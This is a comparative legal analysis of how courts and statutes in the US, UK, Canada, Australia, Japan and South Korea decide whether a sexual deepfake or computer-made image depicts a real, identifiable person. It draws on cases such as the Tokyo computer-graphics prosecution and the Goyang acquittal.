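# How to tell whether a generated sexual image depicts a real, identifiable person

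## What the law asks about the person in the image

A sexual deepfake is a sexual image or video, made or altered by computer, that appears to show a real person. Many countries punish people who share such images of adults without consent. Bailie (2026) compared deepfake laws for the Northern Ireland Assembly in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* and found that a smaller but growing number of countries also punish people who make or request them. In South Korea, the maximum sentence for making one is seven years. Most of these offences protect a particular person, so a prosecutor has to connect the image to a real person whom others can identify. This is usually easy with an ordinary photograph, because somebody stood in front of the camera, but a generated image may be based on one real person, several, or none. Separate laws cover sexual images of children and have their own rules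 about invented people.

### Four kinds of image

An altered photograph starts from a source image, which is a picture of a real person. In *R v MSK* (2026), a case in the Provincial Court of Nova Scotia, the accused had found photographs of former schoolmates on social media, used AI software to turn them into sexual images, and sent the results to some of the women and to another person. Nobody disputed that the images depicted real people. The court had both the source images and the altered ones, and the accused admitted who the women were and that they had not consented. The lawyers argued instead about whether Canada's older criminal definition, which covered a "visual recording of a person", could include a picture that no camera had taken.

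A composite joins parts from different people, or real parts with invented ones. The categories often overlap. The Halifax pictures, for example, were also composites, because they put real faces on bodies the software had made up. Other composites are harder to assign to anyone, such as one woman's face on another's body, or several faces blended into one that belongs to none of them.

An image generated to resemble someone does not have to contain any part of a photograph. The maker has a person in mind and the software produces the entire picture, so the maker's aim and the likeness connect the image to that person.

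An invented face is a generated face that nobody meant to look like a particular person. It can still resemble someone, because there are billions of faces in the world, and a viewer may mistake it for a neighbour without the maker ever finding out.

### Five questions

Deciding whether an image shows "a real person" involves five questions: whether the person exists, whether the maker built the image from them, whether anyone can recognise them, who has to be able to recognise them, and what the maker knew.

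Whether the person exists, whether the maker used a picture of them, and whether a viewer could recognise them can have different answers for the same image. An invented face may resemble a real stranger even though the maker used no picture of her. An image made from a photograph of somebody's torso may contain nothing that a viewer could recognise. A likeness generated from scratch may fool everyone who knows the person. Recognition need not depend on the face. *R v MSK* quotes a 2013 report by a working group of Canadian federal, provincial and territorial officials, who wanted the offence to cover only a "real and identifiable person" but thought that other information, such as text accompanying the picture, could establish who it was.

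It matters who has to recognise the person, because most people's faces are familiar to only a few hundred others. The Legislature of New South Wales' *Crimes Amendment (Intimate Image and Audio Material) Act 2025* (2025) covers images of a "simulated person", which includes a generated figure that resembles an identifiable real person so closely that "a reasonable person who knew the real person" would think the depiction genuine. The standard here is therefore that of an acquaintance. The definition also covers an image that expressly purports to be a genuine depiction of an identifiable real person, so a poor likeness could count if the maker put that person's name on it.

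Lawyers call the maker's knowledge or intention the mental element of an offence. For sexual deepfakes it has two parts that are easy to confuse: knowing that the image represents a real person, and knowing that this person has not consented. Legislators tend to spell out the second part but often leave readers to infer the first from the statute's grammar. Cases of accidental resemblance depend on whether the maker knew the image represented a real person.

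### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The main federal statute in the United States is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which became law on 19 May 2025. It created crimes of publishing or threatening to publish intimate images, and it requires online platforms to remove them.

Under the Act, an "identifiable individual" is someone who "appears in whole or in part" in the image and whose face, likeness or other distinguishing characteristic is displayed in it or in connection with it. That characteristic can be a unique birthmark, so the face need not be shown. A "digital forgery" is an intimate image of an identifiable individual that someone created with software, AI or other technology, including by altering a real picture. A reasonable person viewing the image as a whole must also find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual".

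That test requires judging both whether the picture looks like a photograph and whether it looks like a photograph of her. A reasonable person who has never seen her cannot make the second judgment. The New South Wales legislature specified that the imagined viewer knows the person, but Congress did not, so a court would presumably need authentic pictures of her for comparison.

Convincingly altered photographs fit these definitions best. The words "in part" help bring composites within them, and the person whose face is used will normally qualify. The person whose body is used might also qualify if she has a recognisable birthmark, although it is awkward to call the whole picture indistinguishable from an authentic image of her when it shows another woman's face. Using a source image is not enough by itself to bring a picture within the Act, since a blend of many real people's faces may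 show no identifiable individual.

The word "appears" is slightly awkward for an image generated to resemble someone, since the person was never in the scene. But the definition of a digital forgery covers anything created by technological means and mentions altered photographs only as one included case, so it is hard to read as excluding wholly generated likenesses. An invented face that resembles nobody falls outside the definition because the image depicts no real individual.

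Publishing a digital forgery of an adult is a crime only if the defendant "knowingly" publishes it without the person's consent and either intends or causes psychological, financial or reputational harm. The forgery must also not depict anything the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting, or any matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years. Making such an image and keeping it private is not an offence under this Act.

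Congress did not define "knowingly". The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal briefing for members of Congress, says the word typically requires evidence that a defendant was actually aware of the nature of the material, though courts have sometimes considered evidence of "willful blindness", meaning a deliberate effort not to find out. The prosecution must prove each element beyond reasonable doubt. It is less clear whether a defendant must also know that the image is *of an identifiable individual*. The most natural reading of "knowingly publish a digital forgery of an identifiable individual" is that "knowingly" applies to the whole phrase, because a picture is only a forgery if it falsely depicts someone.

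The removal duty has a much lower standard. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces it and announced the start of enforcement after the deadline of 19 May 2026 (FTC, 2026). Covered platforms must offer a way to request removal and take down the image and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, contact details, and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the depiction is not consensual. A representative may send it.

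A removal request starts from a person's own statement that the image shows them. The Act does not require a source image, an identity document or a face comparison, and the FTC's guidance to businesses doesn't set out an identity check either. In the guidance, the FTC urges platforms to make requests easy to submit, even for people without an account, and warns of penalties of $53,088 per violation.

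If the signature on a request is genuine, it shows that a real person sees herself in the picture. She knows her own face and whether she ever posed for such an image. But she may not know how the maker produced it, and she is still judging by resemblance. Two women who look alike could each send an honest request about the same invented face. A woman who can supply the source image has far better evidence, but the procedure doesn't require her to supply it.

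The platform's decision to remove the picture does little to show that it depicts an identifiable person, because Congress shielded platforms from liability for good-faith removals based on apparent unlawfulness, even when the image later turns out to be lawful. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics regard the removal rules as overbroad partly because this leaves the user who posted the image no way to challenge a removal. The Research Service also notes that the removal section mentions only "intimate visual depictions", so a court might conclude that it doesn't cover digital forgeries, though the FTC's guidance treats them as covered.

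### The English creation offence

Making the image is an offence in England and Wales. Section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created the offence by inserting sections 66E to 66H into the Sexual Offences Act 2003. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought it into force on 6 February 2026.

Under section 66E, a person commits an offence by intentionally creating a "purported intimate image" of another person if the other person does not consent and the creator does not reasonably believe that they consent. The prosecution need not show that the creator published anything, wanted to humiliate the other person or caused harm. Only a magistrates' court can try the case, and the maximum sentence is currently six months. A defendant who proves a reasonable excuse has a defence.

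A purported intimate image appears to show an adult in an intimate state. It must also look like a real photograph or film of that adult, or seem to "include" one, without being merely an unaltered recording. This definition covers altered photographs and convincing generated likenesses, and the word "include" helps it cover composites. It excludes ordinary retouching, so long as the edit neither reveals anything intimate that the original left out nor adds another person. As in the American definition, much depends on how the picture appears, but the section does not specify whose perception counts.

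A's belief that B consented has to be reasonable in all the circumstances, and the court considers any steps A took to find out whether B agreed. This test fits cases where A knows there is a B to ask, such as a man who claims his girlfriend would not have minded. It is of very little use to a man who thought the image depicted no real person.

For the new offences, B has to be a real person. Elsewhere in this part of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, section 79(5) extends references to an image of a person to "an image of an imaginary person", but section 138 switches that rule off for these offences. Without that change, a prosecutor could have argued that an invented adult was a "person" for this purpose, though it would have been odd to ask whether that person consented.

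A companion offence covers requesting such an image, and A can commit it even if nobody makes the image. The request itself can identify B, so a poor likeness would not defeat the charge. The section defines a request as one made to a person or persons, which fits a commission to another human better than an instruction typed into software. Someone who types that instruction looks more like a creator than a requester.

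Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, makes it an offence to make or supply something for use as a generator of purported intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. The test is whether a reasonable person would think the supplier was providing it for that use. A supplier who took "all reasonable steps" to prevent non-consensual images has a defence. Imaginary people are again outside the definition, but the prosecution does not have to identify a particular victim, because the offence depends on what the tool is for.

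### An invented face that resembles a stranger

Suppose a man generates a sexual image of an invented adult. He names nobody, uploads no photograph and has no real person in mind. The face happens to look so much like a woman he has never met that her colleagues would think the picture showed her.

If a man generates a sexual image that resembles a real woman and keeps it on his computer, the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not apply. If he posts it, she will argue that it shows her likeness and that a reasonable person could not tell it from a real picture of her. He will reply that she does not "appear" in it, because a picture of a lookalike is not a picture of her. The text gives some support to both arguments. She can cite the reasonable-person test, which concerns only the finished image, and he can cite the requirement that the image be *of* an identifiable individual.

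His better defence is the word "knowingly", since he knew that he was publishing a sexual image but did not know that she existed. The harm requirement would not protect him, because actual damage to her reputation is enough even if he did not want it. If "knowingly" applied only to the act of publishing, he could be guilty because of a coincidence, which is a strong reason to expect courts to read the word more widely.

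Now one of her colleagues writes to him about the resemblance. If he posts the picture again, he can no longer say he was unaware of her, and his remaining argument is that the picture is not of her. If he leaves the old post up, a court would have to decide whether that counts as publishing, another word that Congress left undefined. Meanwhile, she can send a removal request, and the platform may well act on it within two days, before anyone has decided whether he broke the law.

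In England the question arises earlier, when he makes the image. It is unclear how much "intentionally" covers in the phrase "intentionally creates a purported intimate image of another person". If he must intend the image to be of another person, he is innocent. If he only has to intend to create the image, the other elements are easily met, because the picture appears to be a photograph of her, she did not consent, and he cannot reasonably believe that a woman he has never heard of consented. He would then have to prove a reasonable excuse.

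The narrower reading of the offence is more plausible. Under the wider reading, anyone who generated an image of an invented adult could commit the offence if a real person happened to look the same, so Parliament's decision to exclude imaginary people would protect hardly anyone. The language of consent also supports the narrower reading, though the section does not expressly settle the question.

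If the creator learned about the woman only afterwards, that would not make the earlier creation a crime. A new version made with her in mind would count as a separate creation. Sharing falls under separate rules in section 66B of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, which covers a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state. A man who knew of the resemblance and shared the picture to humiliate her would find it very hard to claim it was an accident.

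Two Australian states show how much the drafting matters. The New South Wales law took effect on 16 February 2026 under the New South Wales Government's *Commencement Proclamation* (2025). The image might well meet its close-resemblance test, but the creation offence also refers to the real person whom the image "is meant to represent", and requires the maker to know that this person did not consent or to be reckless about it. The man in our example meant to represent nobody, so the offence does not cover him. The Parliament of South Australia's *Summary Offences (Humiliating, Degrading or Invasive Depictions) Amendment Act 2025* (2025) uses a similar resemblance test for wholly generated images, but its creation offence states no mental element, and the only defence written into it is the real person's written consent. Read literally, it would cover him, although a court might well read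 in a requirement of knowledge or intent, as courts often do with serious offences.

### A law that does not require recognition

As introduced, British Columbia's *Intimate Images Protection Act* (2023) defines an intimate image as a visual recording or live representation of an individual "whether or not the individual is identifiable" and whether or not anyone has altered it. The provincial government's guidance, *Intimate images and consent*, tells people that they keep their right to privacy even when viewers cannot identify them. Remedies under the Act became available on 29 January 2024, according to *B.C.'s Intimate Protection Act Coming Into Force*, a note by the law firm Blakes.

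The person must still be real and be the one in the picture, but she shows this differently, by satisfying a court or tribunal that the image depicts her. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears many of these claims, applies the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not. Viewers do not need to be able to tell who she is. If someone distributes a picture that leaves out her face, she might rely on the full original or on the messages she first sent it with.

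This is civil law, so the remedies are damages or orders to delete the image and remove it from search results, rather than prison. A respondent who argues that the person in the image had no reasonable expectation of privacy has to prove it. A respondent who honestly and reasonably believed that the person consented has a defence to damages, but not to an application for a protection order.

The stranger whom the image resembles by accident would gain little from this. The resemblance would be her only evidence that the image depicts her, and evidence that the maker had never used a picture of her would count against her claim. Even a deliberate likeness may not be covered if software generated all of it, because the definition begins with a "recording" of an individual, the word the lawyers in Halifax disagreed about.

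Canada's criminal law now treats recordings and generated images separately. The Department of Justice Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* (2026) explains that Parliament passed the reforms on 18 June 2026, with most taking effect a month later. Under the current *Criminal Code*, an intimate image can be a visual recording of a person, and the Code does not expressly require that the person be identifiable. It can also be an electronic or mechanical representation, including one made with AI, but it must show "an identifiable person" and be likely to be mistaken for a recording of that person. The distinction makes sense because a recording shows a real person even when no viewer can name her, while a wholly generated picture may be connected to a real person only by likeness.

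## Tracing an image to its source photograph: the Tokyo computer-graphics case

Prosecutors can also tie a computer-made picture to a real person by finding the photograph its maker worked from. Japanese courts examined this kind of proof in a case about 34 images, which the Tokyo High Court (2017) decided on 24 January 2017 and the Supreme Court of Japan (2020) on 27 January 2020. The charges came under a separate statute on sexual images of children, which the courts read as applying only to real children. The prosecutors therefore had to show that the person in the picture existed, as they would in a case about an adult.

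The accused made the images with photo-editing software, using photographs from old photo books, and sold them online in two collections. He told investigators that he had been a fan of the models in these books and had tried to recreate the photographs as computer graphics after the law banned the books. In court he said instead that he had used the photographs only as references and had drawn the outlines himself as a work of art. The Tokyo District Court, which tried the case in 2016, believed his earlier account and found that he had essentially traced the photographs.

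### Three separate proofs

The trial court required the prosecutors to prove three things about each image: that the source photograph showed a real person, that this person was under 18 when it was taken, and that the computer-made image showed the same person. The High Court approved this approach. The legal scholar Ueda (2016), in *コンピュータグラフィックス（CG）で作成した画像に係る記録媒体が「児童ポルノ」に該当するとされた事例*, describes it as a chain of equations linking the real child to the person in the photograph, and that person to the figure in the computer-made image. If the prosecutors could not prove every link, the charge failed for that image.

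The prosecution relied on an expert to establish the ages of the people in the photographs. Its case failed on seven of the 34 images because, for each, the expert had assessed a different photograph from the one the accused had used.

That left 27 images, and the court asked whether the people in their source photographs had existed. For 21 of them, investigators produced a printed book, either from the accused's home or from Japan's National Diet Library. The books named a photographer or a model, or were labelled "photo collection", and their first editions dated from about 1981 to about 1999. The court reasoned that publishers were unlikely to have invented the people or heavily altered the pictures with the technology of the time, so the photographs must have shown real people.

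For the other six images, nobody could find a book, and the photograph existed only as a data file held by the Tokyo police. Ueda explains that the police had collected these files from 2009 onwards, when image-editing software was already common. The court thought the files might include pictures that had never been in any book, or that somebody had altered so much that they no longer showed the original person. It did not find that any of the six people were invented, but the prosecutors had the burden of proof and could not rule this out, so their case failed on all six images.

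Evidence about age left four of the remaining 21 images. The court compared each of these with its source photograph and found that three showed the same person as their photographs. In the fourth, the outlines did not line up with those in the photograph.

The prosecutors had therefore proved their case for three of the 34 images, all in the later collection. The trial court gave the accused a suspended one-year prison sentence and a fine of 300,000 yen. The High Court formally acquitted him of selling illegal images in the earlier collection and reduced the sentence to the fine alone.

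The prosecutors never had to establish who the people in the photographs were. Takara's *実在の児童の画像を元に作成されたＣＧにつき児童ポルノ製造罪および提供罪が成立するとされた事例* traces this rule to a 2000 judgment of the Osaka High Court, which held that the child must be real but that the prosecution need not be able to identify the child specifically. A model's name in a book helped show that there had been a model, and it would hardly have mattered if the name was a pseudonym. Many offences that protect adults also require that other people be able to recognise the person.

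### What an ordinary viewer can decide

The trial court held that the child in an image was the same as the real child in the photograph if an ordinary person could recognise the image as a faithful depiction of a real child and not an imaginary one. The judges also considered how and why the accused had made the images, and they treated his aim of reproducing the photographs as a reason to find that the children were the same.

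The defence attacked the wording of this test. Read literally, it seemed to criminalise any picture that ordinary people took for a real child, even if the child had never existed. The High Court conceded that the wording was somewhat unclear but rejected this reading. The trial judges had first investigated where each source photograph came from, and had considered the ordinary viewer's impression only for images whose source photograph showed a real person. The person's existence must therefore be proved by other evidence before the viewer's impression is used to decide whether the image depicts that person.

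A viewer can compare a computer image with a photograph and judge whether both show the same person. Without the photograph, the viewer can judge only whether the image looks real, and a skilled artist or a good image generator can make an image look real without using a real person as a model.

The defence also argued that the test was too vague for a criminal offence and would discourage artists, who have long worked from live models. The High Court replied that the law covers only images that a person of ordinary judgement would recognise as showing a particular real child, so anyone who makes such an image can tell that the law applies to it. The judges expected that prosecutors would often be unable to prove the sitter's age or the likeness in famous old paintings, and added that a court could take artistic value into account.

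Ueda thinks the test is clear enough to satisfy Japan's constitution, which requires that ordinary people be able to tell whether a criminal law applies to their conduct. Requiring a perfect match would remove almost all the vagueness, but the law would then cover only straight copies of photographs. But the High Court's reply is less convincing for borderline images. The trial judges rejected the fourth image after comparing its outlines with the photograph in detail. That comparison is more exacting than an ordinary person's glance, and an artist would find its result hard to predict.

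The High Court also rejected an argument that the statute covers only poses that a real child took. The judges held that an image in a different pose can still depict the same child, and that it makes no difference whether the maker traced a photograph or drew the picture by hand. Nothing in this reasoning would exclude an AI-generated image, provided the prosecution could prove whom it showed.

### Composites and the choice between face and body

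According to Ueda, the accused had used more than one photograph for many of his images. The trial court also said of composites in general that if somebody joins child A's face to a sexual photograph of child B, the result depicts B, so long as B is a real child.

Takara considers the opposite situation, in which an ordinary viewer can recognise a real child's face but the maker has altered the sexual part of the picture so that it is no longer that child's. Takara thinks such a picture does not depict a real child in the sense the statute requires. The law's sponsors were less definite. In their guide to the statute, which the defence lawyer Okumura quotes in *日本法の児童ポルノの児童性・実在性の立証*, they wrote that some composites could be illegal, depending on how much of a real child the picture showed. The American definition of a digital forgery, by contrast, supports treating the picture as one of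 the person whose face appears.

Japan's law on intimate images of adults also starts from a photograph. A 2014 statute punishes people who publish private sexual images without consent, but it covers only "photographed" images. Ueda's *性的姿態の描写についての児童ポルノ提供目的製造罪の成立と描写されている人物がその製造時点において18歳未満であることの要否* quotes a guide to the statute, which explains that an edited photograph can still qualify if it is recognisably the same as the image the camera took. A likeness generated entirely by software would be hard to fit into this definition.

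### Whether the person photographed is a victim

The High Court chose a fine over prison partly because the photographs were old. The three images were based on photographs from about 1982 to 1984, and the accused made his versions about 25 to 27 years later. The judges wrote that they did not expect any concrete violation of the photographed children's rights. They considered his conduct wrong only because it encouraged people to see children as objects of sexual desire, which could lead to the abuse of other children.

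This is hard to reconcile with the courts' effort to trace the photographs. If the only harm is to public attitudes, a convincing picture of an invented child would seem just as harmful. Ueda (2017), in *実在の児童の写真を素材として作成されたコンピュータグラフィックスにつき児童ポルノ製造罪及び提供罪の成立を認めた事例*, criticised the judgment as inconsistent because the same judges had said elsewhere that an image recognisably showing a real child could violate that child's rights. The defence cited the passage in its final appeal and argued that the High Court had punished the accused only for harm to society.

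The Supreme Court dismissed the appeal. It held that the statute covers only depictions of a real child, and that the person need not still be under 18 when the image is made, but its main opinion did not give reasons for either point. Justice Atsushi Yamaguchi gave reasons in a concurring opinion, which the court has published in English. He wrote that making a sexual record of a real child is itself exploitation, and that showing the record to other people can exploit the child further. In his view, the offense directly protects the child's interest in not being used in this way, and the law should protect that interest equally after the child turns 18.

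On Yamaguchi's account, the people in the three photographs were victims of what the accused did decades later, even if they never learned of it. On this view, the requirement that an image depict a real person has a clear purpose, which is to ensure that its maker has wronged somebody in particular. Yamaguchi wrote only for himself, but his opinion explains the Court's result better than the High Court's remarks on sentencing.

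### The Nagoya judgment

On 4 June 2026 the Nagoya District Court applied the same statute to AI-generated images. The defendant was a former primary-school teacher who belonged to an online group of teachers. According to Jiji Press's report *AI生成画像も「児童ポルノ」と認定*, he sent another member photographs of two pupils at school activities and had that member turn them into sexual images on an AI image-editing site. The judge found that the faces and poses were the same as in the original photographs, and that the images were elaborate enough for a viewer to mistake them for real photographs.

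This was the first time a Japanese court applied the statute to the possession of sexual deepfakes. The court sentenced the defendant to three and a half years in prison for this and other offences, including sharing secretly filmed videos of pupils. Kyodo News' *Ex-Nagoya teacher gets 3.5 years for sharing voyeuristic student images* reported that he admitted all the charges, so the judge did not have to settle a dispute about whom the images showed. The pupils attended the school where he worked, which left little doubt that they were real children.

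The judge's reasoning is nevertheless hard to reconcile with Takara's view of altered pictures. The face and pose came from a photograph of a real pupil and the sexual part was generated by software, yet the court treated the result as an image of that pupil. The judgment is weak authority on a contested point because the defendant admitted everything, but it moves Japanese practice closer to the laws on adult deepfakes, in which a recognisable face is usually enough.

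Many investigations probably begin with a similar advantage. Jiji Press' *Child Sexual Deepfakes More than Double in Japan in 1st Half* (2026) reports that Japanese police handled 123 cases of AI-made sexual deepfakes of children in the first half of 2026, and that in 83 of them the suspects were the victim's classmates or schoolmates. A suspect who knows the victim can easily get an ordinary photograph of her, and investigators who know who both of them are have a good idea of where to look for it.

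### When there is no photograph to trace

An image generator can also produce a realistic picture from a typed description, so there may be no source photograph to find. In the Tokyo case, the court used the photograph to establish that a real person existed and to identify whom to compare with the computer image. Without a photograph, a court has nothing to compare the image with and cannot apply the ordinary-viewer test. Ueda recognized in 2016 that if an image might be either a photograph or very good computer graphics, and nobody can find an original, the trial court's approach leads to an acquittal even though a real child may have suffered. Ueda thought legislators could usefully discuss a different rule for such images, but would need a better justification than making proof easier. South Korean courts have since acquitted defendants because prosecutors could not prove that there was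 a real victim.

Finding something that looks like a source photograph may not be enough either. The Tokyo judges trusted the printed books partly because their pictures would have been difficult to fake at the time, and distrusted the police files partly because faking pictures had since become easy. By the same reasoning, an undated picture on a suspect's computer is now poor evidence that a real person was photographed, since software could have produced both that picture and the sexual image. Investigators would need to find out where the picture came from, for instance by locating the phone that took it or the person it shows.

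Even if a woman says that the image shows her, the court has to rule out a lookalike. Ueda asked in 2017 whose rights an image violates if it matches photographs of several children. The Tokyo court connected each image to a particular photograph partly through evidence of how the accused had worked. For a generated image, the nearest equivalent is a record of what the user did, such as uploading a picture, typing a name or telling a friend whom the image was supposed to show. A user who did none of these things may still get the face of a real person whose photographs were used to train the generator, which researchers call identity leakage.

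Okumura expects prosecutors to have trouble proving that AI-made images depict real children, and points to defamation as another possible charge. In 2021 the Tokyo District Court held that a composite image was defamatory because it conveyed that the person in it had appeared in a pornographic video. Defamation depends on what viewers will believe about someone they recognise, so a prosecutor might not need the source photograph. The charge will not help if nobody recognises the person in the image.

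## South Korean acquittals when no real victim could be proved

In 2025 the Goyang branch of the Uijeongbu District Court, near Seoul, acquitted a man charged with posting sexual deepfakes on Telegram. His lawyer had argued that the women in the images were virtual people created by AI, according to The Korea Times' *Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional people* (2026). Ueda had foreseen this kind of case, in which a picture looks real and nobody can find an original.

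The charge came under the Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes (the "sexual-violence statute"), which covers false images made from "a person's face, body or voice". Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfake crime indictments surge more than threefold in Korea* (2026) adds that the offence requires the maker to act against that person's will and in a way that may provoke sexual desire or humiliation. The prosecutors therefore had to prove that the woman was real, because an invented woman has no will to act against.

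### The Goyang judgment

According to the reasons quoted in the newspaper Segye Ilbo in August 2026, the judges could not tell whether somebody had joined a nude body to a real person's face or a real woman's nude body to an invented face. They therefore could not be sure that the "unidentified victim" in the indictment existed, and found that prosecutors had not proved the charge beyond reasonable doubt.

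This reasoning seems odd, because both possibilities involve a real person. The first uses a real woman's face and the second uses a real woman's body, and the statute covers both. The acquittal makes sense if the judges also had in mind the defence's argument that software had invented both the face and the body. It would also make sense if they thought the prosecutors had to establish which woman was the victim, but then a man who mixed photographs of several women would be harder to convict than one who used a single photograph. The first explanation fits better with the judges' conclusion, which was about whether the victim existed.

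The South Korean prosecutors' failure to name her does not seem to have caused the acquittal. The Tokyo prosecutors did not have to name the models either, but they had the photo books as evidence that the models existed.

Segye Ilbo dates the Goyang judgment to July 2025. Kyunghyang Shinmun reported in August 2026 that, in August 2025, a court it did not name had acquitted a man who shared AI-made nude images of women in a Telegram chat room. Nobody had proved that the women were real. These are probably the same case, with one newspaper mistaken about the month, but the matching facts do not prove this because many South Korean deepfake prosecutions involve Telegram chat rooms.

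### How many cases fail this way

Segye Ilbo searched LBox, a database of court judgments, for first-instance sexual deepfake cases decided in 2025 and found at least 14 in which the court acquitted the defendant of some or all charges. In six of them, the defendant had possessed or distributed the images, but the court held that the statute the prosecutors had used did not cover those images. In two, which fell under an older version of the law, the prosecutors could not show that the defendant meant to distribute the images. Five more ended in acquittals because of other gaps in the evidence, and in the last case the police had obtained the evidence illegally.

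The newspaper's six acquittals include two kinds of case. In some, as in Goyang, nobody could identify a real person. In the others, the courts knew who the victim was, but the maker had joined a child's face to an adult's body, which took the image outside the separate statute on children. Fewer than six of the acquittals were therefore due to the lack of an identifiable victim.

That number is small compared with the 273 people prosecutors indicted for deepfake crimes under the sexual-violence statute in 2025, up from 62 the year before, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. But acquittals are a poor measure of how often this problem arises. Many investigations presumably begin with a complaint from someone who recognises herself, and prosecutors have little reason to indict when nobody has come forward and the images might be invented.

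### A child's face on another body

The other group of cases comes from the Act on the Protection of Children and Youth against Sex Offenses, which has much heavier penalties. Making illegal material carries a sentence of five years to life in prison, and buying or possessing it carries at least one year. The Act covers material in which a child "appears", as well as material showing a person or representation that viewers can clearly recognise as a child.

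In case 2024Do17801, decided on 14 August 2025, the accused had taken a child's face from a photograph and joined it to the body of an unidentified woman. The Supreme Court of Korea (2025) held that a child "appears" only when the actual child takes part in what the material shows. A composite or deepfake is a created image of the child, so it does not belong in the first of these two categories even when the face is certainly the child's.

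It may still belong in the second, if viewers can clearly recognise the figure as a child. The Court told judges to weigh everything the composite conveys, including:

- the figure's looks and apparent physical maturity
- the person's real age and identity
- where the composite came from and how somebody made it
- its background and the situation it presents

Judges must also consider that legislators wanted to deal strictly with people who treat children as sexual objects. The Court agreed with the Seoul High Court that the pictures did not qualify. But it left in place the accused's conviction on an alternative charge that prosecutors had added under the sexual-violence statute.

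The second factor allows a judge to rely on facts that the picture does not show, such as the age of a well-known singer. Several courts have nevertheless given more weight to how the figure looks. In June 2026 the Seoul High Court ruled on the case of a man who kept 155 deepfakes of underage members of girl groups on his laptop. Ahn Se-yeon (2026) of the business daily Herald Kyungje wrote that the trial judges thought he probably knew the singers were minors but still acquitted him under the child statute. The High Court agreed, citing the make-up and clothing and noting that some images gave the singers' stage names but none gave their ages. Both courts convicted him under the sexual-violence statute, and he received three and a half years in prison for this and many other offences.

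Three days earlier, the Cheonan branch of the Daejeon District Court had acquitted a man who paid 20,000 won, about $14, for composites of underage entertainers. As Lee Won-yul (2026) reported in the same newspaper, the judges said that being in an idol group does not make it common knowledge that a singer is under 19. They also said the pictures were so crude that anyone could see they were composites.

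The lawyer Cho Yeon-bin told Ahn that this approach protects children who look young and fails those who look older. Another lawyer, Park Ji-young, said that other lower courts had relied on a group's fame and reached the opposite result, so the outcome seems to depend on how famous the judge thinks the singers are. Both criticisms are fair. The Supreme Court listed real age and identity as factors to weigh, and a named celebrity's age is easy to check. But the statute also requires that viewers can *clearly* recognise a child, and a judge who reads "clearly" strictly will look mainly at the picture.

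In these cases, the courts identified the victim by her face, then judged the figure's age from the whole picture, including a body that was not hers. None of the cases was about whose face it was.

Prosecutors relied on the child statute, though the sexual-violence statute fitted better, because only the child statute punished buyers at the time. In Newspim's *K팝이 만든 가장 비싼 얼굴, 2만 원에 복제되다* (2026), the entertainment lawyer Lee Yong-hae explains that buying a deepfake was not an offence under the sexual-violence statute until October 2024. Lee discusses a man who bought 87 composites of three 17-year-old singers in January 2024. The Anyang branch of the Suwon District Court acquitted him in January 2026.

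A later Supreme Court ruling has partly closed this gap. The Court held that possession continues until the holder deletes the files or otherwise gives them up (SBS News, 2026), so someone who saved deepfakes before October 2024 and still had them afterwards can be guilty of possessing them. On that reasoning, a buyer like the one in Anyang could be charged under the sexual-violence statute if he kept the pictures.

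### The face and the body

A composite of two real women has two possible victims, and South Korean courts have generally treated the woman whose face it shows as the victim. In the Supreme Court's 2025 case, the victim was the child whose face the accused had used, and the judges referred to the other person only as an unidentified woman. The man in the possession case had 195 false images, some of which put the faces of university classmates and other acquaintances on the bodies of women he did not know. The Supreme Court argument in his case was about when he had possessed the images, and did not depend on whose bodies they showed.

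The Tokyo trial court, by contrast, said that an image joining one child's face to a sexual photograph of another child depicts the child whose body is shown. Identifying the person by the face makes sense if the harm is that people will believe something false about a woman they recognise. But if the harm is that somebody has made sexual use of a woman's picture without asking her, the woman whose body is shown has at least as good a claim to be the person depicted.

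The South Korean statute seems broad enough to cover both women. Its phrase "a person's face, body or voice" does not say that anyone has to recognise the person. On that reading, joining an invented face to a real woman's body is an offence against her, but it would be very difficult to prove. Few people can recognise a stranger's body, and the woman may never find out about the picture. Prosecutors would have to find the source image and then show that the maker had acted against her will. If she was an adult performer, she may have agreed to the original photograph without agreeing to this use of it.

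There is similar doubt in the United States, where C.A. Goldberg, a law firm that represents victims of online sexual abuse, is unsure whether the TAKE IT DOWN Act protects a woman whose body appears under someone else's face. The firm regards both her and the woman whose face is used as victims, and mentions adult performers whose bodies and labour deepfake makers take without consent. The Act protects only identifiable people, so finding the source photograph may not help a woman whose body has no recognisable mark. In South Korea, she would probably be covered once investigators found the photograph.

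A 2025 Texas bill on sexual images of children combines the two approaches in part of its definition. The child must be recognisable as an actual person, by face, likeness or a feature such as a birthmark, and somebody must have used a picture of that child to make the image. This part of the definition would not cover an image of an anonymous body or a likeness that software produced without a picture of the child.

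If the law protects both women, a court does not have to choose between them. The Goyang judges' uncertainty about which part was real would then matter less if the prosecutors could show that at least one part was, but they could not rule out that both were artificial.

### The bill on invented people

A bill in the National Assembly would remove the need to prove that the person shown is real. Huh Young of the ruling Democratic Party and nine other lawmakers introduced it in September 2025 as an amendment to the sexual-violence statute. It would cover sexual material showing an invented person or representation that could be mistaken for a real individual. Making or distributing such material with AI or similar technology would carry up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won, about $36,000. Buying, possessing, storing or watching it would carry up to three years in prison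 or a fine of up to 30 million won.

The South Korean bill would cover an image if the woman in it looks as if she might exist, whether or not she does. The Tokyo High Court refused to read Japanese law that way. Under the bill, the man in Goyang could have been convicted however the images were made, as long as they were realistic.

Huh's bill reached a subcommittee of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee on 27 July 2026, and The Korea Times reported on 11 August that it had gone to detailed review. The Assembly amended the same statute on 17 September. Seoul Shinmun (2026) described that amendment as one of 51 bills reorganising the work of police and prosecutors, and did not mention any provision on invented people. Huh's bill appears to be still pending as of December 2026.

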